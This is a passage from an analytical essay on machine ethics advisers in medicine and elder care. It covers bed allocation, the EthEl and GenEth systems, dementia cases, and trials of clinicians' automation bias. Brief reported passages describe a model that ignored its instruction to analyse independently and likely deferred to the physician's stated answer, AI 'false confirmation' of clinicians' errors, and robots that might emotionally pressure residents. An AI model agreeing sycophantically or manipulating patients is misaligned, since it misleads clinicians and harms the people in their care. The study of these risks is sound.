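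The evidence is also unusually weak, because the decision often depends on predicting whether the man will hurt himself or someone else, and such predictions are wrong about many people. Doctors can release him later, but they cannot give back the weeks he spent detained or easily regain his trust. The adviser should therefore send his case straight to the clinicians and independent reviewers who are legally responsible for it. A simple checklist can confirm that they have done the required assessments.

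### Scarce beds and the principle of justice

Justice matters most when patients compete for the same resource. Suppose three people need one intensive care bed. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with it | Years left if they survive | Expected years gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, 30 | 70% | 90% | 50 | 10 |
| Ben, 60 | 10% | 60% | 18 | 9 |
| Carl, 80 | 2% | 25% | 6 | 1.4 |

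Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl all need the same bed. Ana should get it if the aim is to gain the most years of life. Ben should get it if the aim is to save the most lives, because the bed raises his chance of survival by 50 percentage points, compared with 20 for Ana and 23 for Carl. Carl should get it if the sickest patient has priority. A lottery would give each of them an equal chance. Software can quickly apply any of these rules, but the medical facts do not determine which rule is fair.

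Ranking patients by years gained can also penalise people who already have a shorter life expectancy because of poverty or disability. Aiming to save the most lives instead avoids part of this problem, but poor health still lowers some patients' chances of benefiting.

METHAD left out justice, and Benzinger and colleagues found surprisingly little discussion of justice in the wider literature on these tools. They suggest that METHAD's omission may be one reason. Another may be that many of the publications come from the United States, where access to care depends more on what people can afford.

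Supporters of the proposed tool for choosing surgical patients hope that an objective estimate of risk would stop surgeons from turning people away because of race or poverty. Critics reply that a model trained on past decisions could repeat the bias in them, and that hospitals could adjust predictions to suit their budgets. A hospital could reduce the second danger by publishing the formula and having outsiders check who gets surgery.

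Language models are no better placed to choose a rule. The preference for equal shares that Zhao and colleagues found does not help with allocating beds, because a bed cannot be divided. GPT-4.1 also wrote all of their vignettes and simulated the experts who first criticised them, so the assumptions about fairness in its output may have shaped the results.

The hospital or health authority should choose a rule in public before the beds run out, with patients and disabled people taking part. An adviser could then check each case against the rule and flag any forbidden reason for a decision, such as a patient's wealth. If no rule exists, the adviser should refer the decision to the person in charge of admissions. Otherwise, whoever set the program's default would be choosing between Ana, Ben and Carl without having met them.

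## What would it do in elder care?

Care home staff have to decide what to do when a resident leaves his tablets on the breakfast tray or objects to a sensor in his bedroom, and what to tell a widow who asks when her husband is coming home. Few of their decisions resemble the choice between Ana, Ben and Carl. Less is at stake than when a patient refuses a transfusion, but the same questions come up again the next day, and an adviser installed in the home would be present each time.

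The surgeon asks for advice once and then decides whether to act on it. A system in a care home may itself speak to a resident or message a nurse, so it acts as well as advises. Residents may be lucid at breakfast and confused by evening, so a capacity assessment can be wrong by the end of the day. Small error rates also add up. If a sensor checked 40 residents once an hour and raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, staff would get nearly ten false alarms a day and would probably soon stop hurrying to respond.

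### EthEl and the missed tablet

EthEl is the Andersons' system for deciding when to remind a patient to take medication and when to tell somebody that he hasn't. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, which the Andersons wrote in 2010, describes how they put its principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao can walk to the patient, bring the tablet, talk to him and email an overseer, who is typically a doctor. The overseer first enters:

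- when the dose is due;
- the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to occur;
- the most good that taking it could do, and how long before that good is lost.

The program turns these entries into scores on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. As the hours pass without the tablet, acting scores higher on the first two duties and doing nothing scores lower.

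Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give thresholds for a later version of the principle. Harm and autonomy scores run from −1 to +1, and benefit scores from −2 to +2. Notifying the overseer is preferable to not notifying if it is:

- at least 1 better on preventing harm;
- at least 3 better on benefit; or
- at most 1 worse on harm, at most 3 worse on benefit and at most 1 worse on autonomy.

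In the worked example, notifying scores −1 on autonomy and keeping quiet scores +1. Notifying therefore scores 2 points lower on autonomy, and only the first two clauses can justify it.

Suppose a man's painkiller is due at 10:00. His doctor has entered that, without it, he will lose some comfort after an hour and be in real pain after three. The times and entries below are invented, but the robot's behaviour follows a scenario in the same article. Scores are listed in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

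| Time | Notify | Do not notify | Difference | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Waits, because nothing is due |
| 10:00 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Reminds him; he is chatting and says "later", which it accepts |
| 11:00 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Waits |
| 13:00 | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | Reminds him again and explains why; if he still ignores it, tells a nurse |

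At 11:00 he has lost some benefit, but a difference of 2 is below the threshold of 3. At 13:00 the harm clause applies.

The thresholds overlap, and the problem is absent from this table only because the scores move in whole steps on both sides. If notifying were exactly 1 better on harm, the first clause would rank notifying above keeping quiet. But the robot sorts actions by comparing them in both directions, so the third clause would also rank keeping quiet above notifying. Anderson and Anderson let the robot choose freely between equally ranked actions, so it might or might not call the nurse. A solver of the kind described earlier would find this overlap before it affected a resident.

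A larger problem is that the robot's principle no longer protects autonomous refusals, even though Scientific American says it assumes an adult, competent patient. MedEthEx told doctors to challenge a refusal only if it was not fully autonomous. Under the robot's principle, enough harm justifies reporting a refusal, however much that infringes the patient's autonomy. This hardly matters when a man has forgotten a tablet, but it matters a good deal for a woman who has stopped her water tablets because she is tired of rushing to the toilet and has told her doctor why. The robot would report her every day. It should instead record her decision and stop reminding her about that drug or reporting that she hasn't taken it, unless she changes her mind or someone has reason to doubt her capacity.

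What the duty scores mean also depends on how they are combined. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes a patient called Edith, gives reminding her an autonomy score of −1 and not reminding her +2, and adds up each action's scores. An hour after the missed dose, reminding totals −1 and not reminding totals 2, so EthEl waits. Later, reminding scores +1 on both harm and benefit. If not reminding scores −1 on both, the totals are 1 and 0, and EthEl reminds her. But the principle from MedEthEx always accepts a fully autonomous refusal, which is what +2 represents, so it would never allow the reminder. The critics' sum is easier to follow than the Andersons' clauses, but it removes their protection for a fully autonomous refusal like Edith's.

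### GenEth

Elder care needs principles for more than medication. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth, a program that helps an ethicist work out such principles using the same learning technique as MedEthEx. GenEth starts with no list of duties. The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, says which is better, and names the features that make it better and how strongly each is present. The program then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

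GenEth is most useful when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. It flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a missing feature or use a finer scale. For example, she might say that the robot should report one resident's missed tablet but not another's. When the program flags this, she may realise that the first resident agreed to such reports when he moved in, and add consent as a feature.

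To test the principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. That is respectable but may be inflated, because about 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist. If that ethicist agreed every time, the other four agreed 85% of the time. If all 17 disagreements concerned new cases, agreement on those would be about 69%. The written questions also didn't test getting the facts right, which is the step that goes wrong most easily in a care home.

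In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz give a robot six actions: charging its battery, looking for a task, engaging with a patient, reminding, warning and notifying. Reminding scores 0 on autonomy, warning −1 and notifying −2, so each step needs a stronger reason than the last. These graded responses suit elder care better than a single choice between silence and an email. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the approach in a simulated and a real elder-care robot.

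### Stepping in between patient and carer

Parkinson's disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so a carer may wrongly think that a patient is bored or hostile. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin designed a robot to mediate between patients and carers. Its "intervening ethical governor" is a set of rules about how the two should treat each other, and the robot speaks up when one of them breaks a rule. Triggers include a raised voice, a patient who withdraws into silence, and someone trying to leave the room. Arkin had earlier proposed a governor to stop military robots from using unlawful force, but this one prompts people to behave better instead of restricting the robot.

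The triggers are easy to detect, but they can mislead. Parkinson's often makes speech quieter, so a rule based on loudness will flag an exasperated wife more often than an exasperated husband who has the disease. His silence may be a symptom. Shim and Arkin explored older adults' reactions in a small interview study. Interviews can show whether interruptions seem acceptable, but not whether a couple would still welcome them after many in one week.

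Scheutz describes a robot that interferes less. It helps older adults with Parkinson's sort their medications, and adjusts how much cognitive and social support it gives to leave them as much control as possible. The same graded approach would suit reminders. A plain reminder leaves the decision with the resident, but a robot that pleads or looks hurt uses the resident's feelings to pressure them. Robotics researchers have proposed preventing emotional manipulation by restricting which actions the machine may select, much like the ban on manipulation proposed earlier for the adviser's output.

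### Whose values?

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, calls the Andersons' system the most detailed and promising attempt of its kind, but objects that it relies on ethical experts, includes too few values and applies the same rules to everyone. She would start by interviewing people in care about what matters to them. Each user would then choose between options in everyday scenarios, such as how insistently the system should check on someone who hasn't moved. The system would build a profile of the user's values from these choices and keep adjusting it. For example, it would check more often on someone who fears lying undiscovered after a fall than on someone who prizes independence.

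She is right that EthEl's three duties leave out some values. Privacy is not among them, although emailing an overseer affects it. She is also right that no ethicist can say how often a particular woman would like to be disturbed. Her objection to experts is weaker for constraints, because surveys are a risky source for them.

Misselhorn worries about adaptive preferences, as when old people come to believe that they deserve little, and suggests discussing such views with them in interviews. A system that constantly learns from daily behaviour cannot have that discussion. If a resident complains about a camera for a month and then gives up, the software may wrongly record that he accepts it. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to answer the scenarios, so staff should offer them early.

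Older people do not speak with one voice about these systems. Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care*, held five focus groups with 30 people aged 65 or over in and around Ulm, in Germany. The subject was software that would advise hospital staff on older surgical patients, so the findings carry over to care homes only in part. The researchers distinguished three attitudes:

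| | Trusting | Proactive | Sceptical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in doctors who use AI | Complete | If they explain the system and involve the patient | None |
| Say over whether doctors use it | None wanted | A right to demand it | A right to reject it |
| Explanations | Unnecessary | Highly important | Doubtful that AI can give them |

A single consent form would suit only some participants. They wanted humans to make the final decision, but several expected that busy doctors would come to trust the software blindly. Participants also worried about who would see their data, and one called data security "full of holes". Most opposed private funding because they wanted to keep profit out of the care of older patients. Technical knowledge made no major difference to their views.

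The groups probably provide little evidence about people with dementia. Participants had to understand a written invitation and follow a discussion, and Parchmann and colleagues recruited partly through mailing lists for older adults interested in education. Participants also expected severe illness to make people more receptive to whatever treatment seemed most likely to work, so a person's opinion of a machine at 68 may change by 88.

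Reminder and companion devices are already in people's homes. Since 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging has distributed ElliQ, a tabletop companion that starts conversations and gives medication reminders. It is not sold as an ethics adviser, but it has to make some of the same decisions as EthEl, such as how often to repeat itself. Elsewhere, older people who tried a home monitoring system reported feeling safer and more independent, and their families had more peace of mind, though the users had all agreed to try it.

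When ethicists disagree, a hospital adviser can escalate the case instead of giving an answer, but a device in a resident's room may be asked a question when nobody else is there to answer it.

### The widow who asks for her husband

A woman with dementia asks the device when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. If she asks five times a day, she will ask more than 1,800 times a year.

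Those who would tell her the truth argue that dementia does not cancel a person's claim to honesty. A lie treats her as someone to be managed, and it often suits the staff more than her. She may also catch them out, since people with dementia can later remember what they had forgotten, and then she has reason to distrust everyone who cares for her. Those who would say that he is at the shops reply that the truth makes her grieve as if for the first time, and then she forgets and asks again. On their view, nonmaleficence outweighs honesty because she gains nothing from information she cannot retain.

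Both sides can usually accept an answer that neither lies nor announces the death. "You're missing him. What was he like?" responds to what she probably wants, and it may reveal, for example, that she is frightened or needs help getting to bed. This should be the device's normal reply. The adviser could also reasonably recommend it to a new carer who doesn't know what to say.

It fails when she asks outright whether her husband is dead. Repeatedly dodging the question is also a kind of deception. The device should not tell her that he is alive, and it must never answer in his voice, even if that might comfort her. It should say that this is something to talk about with someone she knows, and fetch that person. Her family and carers can agree beforehand what they will say, using anything she said on the subject while she was well. A daughter who decides on a bad night that a lie is the kindest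 thing can take responsibility for it, and can see from her mother's face whether it was. A company that programs the lie gives it to thousands of widows without anyone present deciding whether each of them needs it.

### The man who refuses the sensor

A man of 84 has fallen twice at night. His daughter wants a camera in his bedroom, and he refuses.

If he has capacity for this decision, his refusal of the camera should work as a constraint, as refusing an operation would. The usual argument for the camera is that a fall could leave him on the floor for hours, and that being monitored might let him stay in his own flat instead of moving to a nursing home. Those are good reasons for him to agree, and the adviser can help his daughter put them to him. Her own worry is real too and should be heard, but neither her worry nor those reasons entitle anyone to install the camera without his agreement.

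The case is harder if he lacks capacity. One position is that his safety then decides the matter, because he cannot weigh the risk. The other is that being watched is distressing and undignified whether or not he can explain why, and that staff who ignore his protests will find it easy to ignore other people's. His objection should count heavily but not settle the question. The adviser could remove any option that is more intrusive than the danger requires. It could rule out a camera, for instance, because a pressure mat that alerts staff when he gets up would serve nearly the same purpose. The adviser would also recommend a trial with an end date, and a record of how many real falls the mat detected and how often it woke him unnecessarily.

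His capacity may also change during the day. If he agrees to the mat every morning but objects to it at 3 a.m., staff should ask him in the morning what he wants them to do when he objects at night. If he keeps pulling the mat out or is clearly frightened by it, they should stop using it and review the plan, whatever he said in the morning.

This case is especially difficult for an adviser that works from sensors, because a resident who refuses monitoring also withholds most of the information the adviser needs. Developers will be tempted to make consent to monitoring a condition of the service. A home should insist that the reminders and the advice to staff still work from information that people enter by hand, even if they work less well, because residents who refuse monitoring would otherwise get worse care.

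### The directive and the contented patient

Ronald Dworkin discussed the third case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture over and over, enjoyed her peanut-butter sandwiches and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, when fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Now she has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

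Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole has gone as one thinks it should. Autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier decision, made when she could, still has authority, and her present pleasure does not override it.

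Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this sacrifices a living patient to the opinions of a former self. People who sign such documents usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they cannot revise their instructions once they find out. Many people also don't think of their lives as stories that a bad ending would spoil. Dresser even questions whether someone with severe dementia is, in the relevant sense, the same person who signed. She would base the decision on Margo's current interests, and Margo is enjoying herself. Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between them. She argues that many patients with moderate dementia can still value things as well as enjoy them, which gives their present wishes some authority of their own.

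The main questions are whether a competent person has authority over a later self who no longer shares her concerns, and how much she understood when she exercised that authority. The second question is partly factual. A retired nurse who cared for her own mother through dementia and wrote "even if I seem happy" foresaw this situation, but a man who ticked a box on a form at 60 probably didn't.

The constraint that protects the unconscious Jehovah's Witness does not simply carry over to Margo. Both women have a valid directive, but the unconscious woman has no present wishes that conflict with hers. An adviser that applied the same constraint to Margo would side with Dworkin without disclosing it, and one that considered only her present welfare would side with Dresser. The adviser should show the directive's exact wording, its date, what Margo knew when she wrote it, and what her carers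 have observed of her daily life, and then escalate the case.

Pneumonia can't be left untreated for long while a committee deliberates. If the directive doesn't mention contentment and she takes the tablets willingly, doctors should start the antibiotics while the people who knew her confer. This favours Dresser's side for a day or two, and it may defeat the directive altogether if she recovers quickly. But doctors can stop the treatment later, as with S's tube feeding. If she had written that the refusal applied even if she seemed happy, the case for starting would be much weaker, and the person on call should decide before the first dose.

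An adviser could do more good years earlier, when someone is drafting an advance directive. It could ask, "If you have dementia and seem to be enjoying life, should doctors still follow this?"

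## Should clinicians rely on its advice?

By definition, a machine ethics adviser leaves the decision to a person. This protects patients only if that person can recognise bad advice and reject it. Experiments on moral advice and on diagnostic software suggest that people often fail to, though none of the studies below tested clinicians using an ethics adviser.

### How moral advice changes people's judgements

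In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave contradictory answers. The researchers then showed each of their American participants one of the answers and asked them to judge a case about a runaway trolley. In one version, throwing a switch would divert the trolley from five people to one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley was to push a stranger off a bridge.

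Participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority view. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made also moved towards it. The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the rest could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice.

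*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up study of 1,269 people that tested whether the chatbot's arguments explained its influence on moral judgments. Some participants read the advice with its reasons, and others read only the recommendation. The table gives the share who then thought it right to push the stranger.

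| Named source | Reasons included? | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

Neither the source of the advice nor whether it included reasons made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it. If so, people follow moral advice too readily in general, and chatbots add to the problem mainly by making such advice easy to get.

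Neither experiment included a group without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared 1,814 Japanese participants who received advice with 111 who did not. Advice changed judgements about the switch dilemma but not the bridge dilemma, where Krügel and colleagues had found their largest effect. Ikeda suggests that people resist advice when an act provokes strong negative feelings. If so, surgeons might resist bad advice in the transfusion case, since most would recoil from sedating a patient to override her. But Ikeda's results conflict with those of Krügel and colleagues, and nobody has explained why.

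Later work also points to a substantial effect. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement after reading a counterargument from a language model (32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma). The study did not compare this with the effect of a human's counterargument. Distrust of machines does not offer much protection either. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people preferred AI advice in 27% of dilemmas at first, and in 47% once they had seen how good it was.

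### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Trolley problems are a poor guide to how surgeons would behave, because surgeons have professional rules to follow and a real patient in front of them. Trials with clinicians are a better guide, but they concern diagnosis and treatment, where researchers can identify wrong answers. These trials measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

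*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That average includes the three cases without planted errors, so the drop on the other three was presumably about twice as large.

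Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would be unusually bad, but the early run of correct answers is realistic. A surgeon who has seen an ethics adviser handle 50 ordinary cases well may not check its advice carefully on the next one.

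Other results are milder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that AI improved performance overall, with an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but this finding is weak because few decisions were biased. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors worse, which matters for the bleeding woman, whose surgeon may have only minutes.

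It is unclear whether clinicians would follow ethical advice more or less readily than diagnostic advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. If so, the risk of deferring too much is probably lowest for settled duties, since a surgeon can look up the rule on refusals by competent patients, and highest for contested cases, which have no agreed answer to check against.

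### Do warnings and explanations help?

A warning can help if it is specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

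An ethics adviser could not easily copy this. It has no accuracy score from an agreed benchmark to display, and a rating from other models is useful only if those models make different mistakes. The Mayo Clinic results give reason to doubt that they do.

Explanations have a worse record of protecting against bad advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice, and another found that explanations containing errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers removed much of the benefit that less experienced physicians got from AI, and that showing the model's reasoning did not restore it. An explanation can still be useful to someone who checks it, but a hospital should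 not count it as a safeguard.

Withholding doubtful advice also has a drawback. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) assigned 259 clinicians either to see inaccurate AI predictions or to have them hidden. Hiding them prevented much of the harm, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. An ethics adviser that escalates a case should therefore display a message that it has reached no recommendation and why, rather than showing nothing.

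### The moral-deference argument

Suppose the advice is right. The adviser classes a transfusion as impermissible, and the surgeon holds back for no other reason. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many of them think something has gone wrong even though the woman gets what she asked for. The argument runs as follows:

1. A good clinician does the right thing and also understands why it is right.
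2. A clinician who acts only because a machine recommended it does not understand why.
3. A clinician owes the patient a justification, and "the software advised it" is not one.
4. So clinicians should not defer to a machine on moral questions, even if it is reliable.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills defends something close to the first premise. She holds that people who understand why an act is right can explain why in their own words and draw the right conclusion in similar cases, and that people can know what to do because someone has told them, without having this ability.

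Patients care mostly about what happens to them, so the bleeding woman would rather have a surgeon who withholds a transfusion without understanding why she refuses it than a thoughtful one who overrides her. But understanding affects what the surgeon does next. Some Jehovah's Witnesses will accept their own blood if a machine collects it during the operation, cleans it and returns it. A surgeon who understands that her faith decides what she can accept will ask about this, but one who knows only that transfusion is forbidden may not think to ask, and she could die as a result.

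The second premise is too strong, because advice can teach. A junior doctor may follow a recommendation and understand the reason for it a few days later. But the 2025 experiment by Krügel and colleagues gives reason for caution. If people reach the same judgement whether or not they see the reasons, showing them the reasons does not prove that they have absorbed them. A hospital could check whether the surgeon has absorbed them by asking him to write one sentence to the patient explaining his decision, without mentioning the adviser.

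The most common reply to the argument against deferring to software is that clinicians already defer to ethics committees. A surgeon who tells a patient "the committee decided" has justified the decision no better than one who cites software. But the surgeon can ask a committee whether its advice would change if the patient had children, and its members can visit her and be persuaded that they were wrong. A language model will also answer follow-up questions, but nobody takes responsibility for its answers. The comparison shows that unthinking deference is a fault whoever gives the advice, though deference is sometimes acceptable, for instance when there is no time to think.

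Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu offer a different defence in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). They start from the philosophical idea of an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. People fall well short of this, and a machine might come closer. Their adviser would apply moral principles chosen by the user, so it would help users apply their own values rather than borrow the machine's. Someone who wants to eat ethically might similarly rely on an app that reports how each farm treats its animals.

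This answers the deference argument well for private decisions. In a hospital, however, the user is the surgeon, and the decision is about someone else's body. If the surgeon believes that saving life comes before everything, an adviser that followed his principles would help him transfuse the patient.

On balance, the argument against moral deference is strongest in unresolved disputes, where an adviser should not give a verdict anyway, because a surgeon who takes one side on a machine's recommendation has no reasons of his own to offer the family. The argument is weak for settled duties, because the adviser is reminding surgeons of reasons they already hold. Most surgeons, for example, already accept that they must respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment.

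### Does ethical advice need empathy?

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, go further and argue that moral judgement at the bedside cannot come from a machine. They follow the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They accept that AI helps with the first two, but argue that the third requires someone who can respond to another person's suffering, whereas an algorithm can process signs of distress without being moved by them. They also avoid building their account on the four principles, because developers might turn a clear list of principles into code that overrules the clinician.

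The objection is convincing against a machine that replaces the clinician, but less convincing against an adviser, because the surgeon can still sit with the woman. Empathy can also mislead him, for instance if pity makes him too quick to judge her confused.

But empathy also helps clinicians find things out. A nurse who notices that the woman stops talking whenever her brother comes in has learned something that changes the case, and the adviser won't have that information unless the nurse enters it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues conclude that clinical judgement should come first and that no workflow should force clinicians to accept an output. Both demands are reasonable, and an adviser can meet them.

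### One adviser and many patients

ValuePrism showed that a language model gives nearly the same answer every time, so one product could bias thousands of decisions in the same direction.

An ethics adviser could also change its users' moral inclinations. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot on deontological principles and another on utilitarian ones. They had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone, discuss them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judge them alone again two weeks after that. They scored each person's inclination to keep moral rules separately from their inclination to secure the best outcome. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it was built on and left the other roughly unchanged.

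Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the first inclination and 0.98 on the second, both large effects. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu, Kim and colleagues call the decay slight, though the first gap had shrunk by about two fifths. Because participants judged the same dilemmas each time, some may have remembered their answers. Still, the result suggests that a doctor who consults one adviser for years might apply its priorities to patients she never asks it about.

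Uniformity is an advantage for constraints, since whether the woman can refuse blood should not depend on who is on call. It does harm where reasonable patients want different things. The best-known demand that systems allow for these differences comes from the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), she discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. She argues that if designers rank treatments by, say, length of survival, they have decided what the patient should care about, and the computer repeats the old paternalism of doctors. She wants "value-flexible" systems, which take the individual patient's values as an input.

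In an invented example, one cancer treatment offers 24 months at half of normal quality of life and another offers 18 months at 80%. The first ranks higher on survival alone, but the second ranks higher when survival is multiplied by quality, with 14.4 quality-adjusted months against 12. A value-flexible adviser would ask the patient whether length or quality of life matters more and rank the treatments accordingly. Even that may be too crude, because a man whose daughter is getting married in 20 months may want the first treatment however bad he expects to feel, and no general setting for length against quality would reveal that.

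A constrained adviser can still adapt to individual patients, because many of its constraints already depend on the patient's wishes. The rule on refusals protects any refusal, whatever her reason. She can waive confidentiality by letting the surgeon talk to her brother. She can also ask not to hear her prognosis, or let her sister decide for her, and the adviser should treat either choice as an exercise of her autonomy.

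The adviser cannot adapt its ranking to a patient's values when the constraint protects somebody else. The man with HIV may value secrecy above everything, but he has no right to give up his wife's safety for it. The values must also be the patient's own. If a clinician fills in the form from a guess about what Jehovah's Witnesses believe, the adviser will tailor its ranking to a stereotype.

### What should appear on the screen?

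The only direct comparison of advice formats here comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain over working alone |
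| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the top item | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format. It looks best across all cases, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced reasoning. The evidence against the ranked list is clearer. Radiologists accepted its top item far more often when it was wrong, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks as if someone has already considered them.

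This is a reason for caution about the six-step design described earlier, which ranks the options its constraints permit. The effect may not carry over, because ethical options differ from diagnoses. But the adviser could list the permitted options unranked at first, and show its ranking only after the clinician has stated a preference.

A recommendation without an explanation suits settled duties, because it is quick to read and the surgeon can check it against a rule he knows. It is the worst choice for contested questions, since the trolley experiments show how easily an unexplained recommendation sways people.

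Presenting arguments on both sides suits those questions better. Krügel and colleagues recommend that chatbots do this and attach a caveat, but they did not test the format. It would be a mistake in the transfusion case, because giving equal space to the argument for forced treatment would make a settled question look open. The adviser must also avoid favoring a side, unlike the models in ValuePrism, which discussed both sides and then picked one.

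The last format is an adviser that warns clinicians only when a duty is at risk. If the surgeon orders blood for a patient whose notes record a refusal, the warning names the duty. Clinicians still think for themselves most of the time, so this format should affect their judgement and values the least. No trial of such an adviser was available to compare with the other formats. The experiment on hidden predictions suggests that the main danger is clinicians taking the lack of a warning as approval. The adviser would also need a low rate of false alarms. Even so, it is the most promising format for constraints, provided that the screen shows which duties the adviser has checked and which it has not.

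### Recording the clinician's view first

An adviser can object to a surgeon's plan only if the surgeon first enters what he intends to do and why. Doing so would also lead him to form his own view before he reads the adviser's. In their comment on METHAD, Rahimzadeh and colleagues raised the concern that people anchor on the first evidence they see, however weak.

The best trial of this idea gives it only modest support. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians diagnose difficult cases with a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion first, and the other wrote down their own before seeing it. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, which is not a significant difference. Both scores were higher than the 75% that the second group had scored before consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group did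 8.9 points better than the second.

That result is less damaging than it looks because GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians did with its help, so anchoring on it mostly meant anchoring on good answers. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad, which is when an independent view should matter most. The extra time needed was small, about a minute per case.

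Everett and colleagues also noticed an unexpected problem. The model received the physician's answer along with the case, and although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first, the transcripts suggested that it did not. An adviser that receives the statement "I intend to transfuse" may be more likely to agree. The program should therefore produce its own analysis before it receives the clinician's view.

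Advice that agrees with the clinician can also be risky. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research estimating that "false confirmation", in which an AI endorses a clinician's mistake and the clinician stops checking, could affect 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the AI and the clinician are. When the advice relies on the surgeon's own entry about capacity, the screen should show this and should not present agreement as a second opinion.

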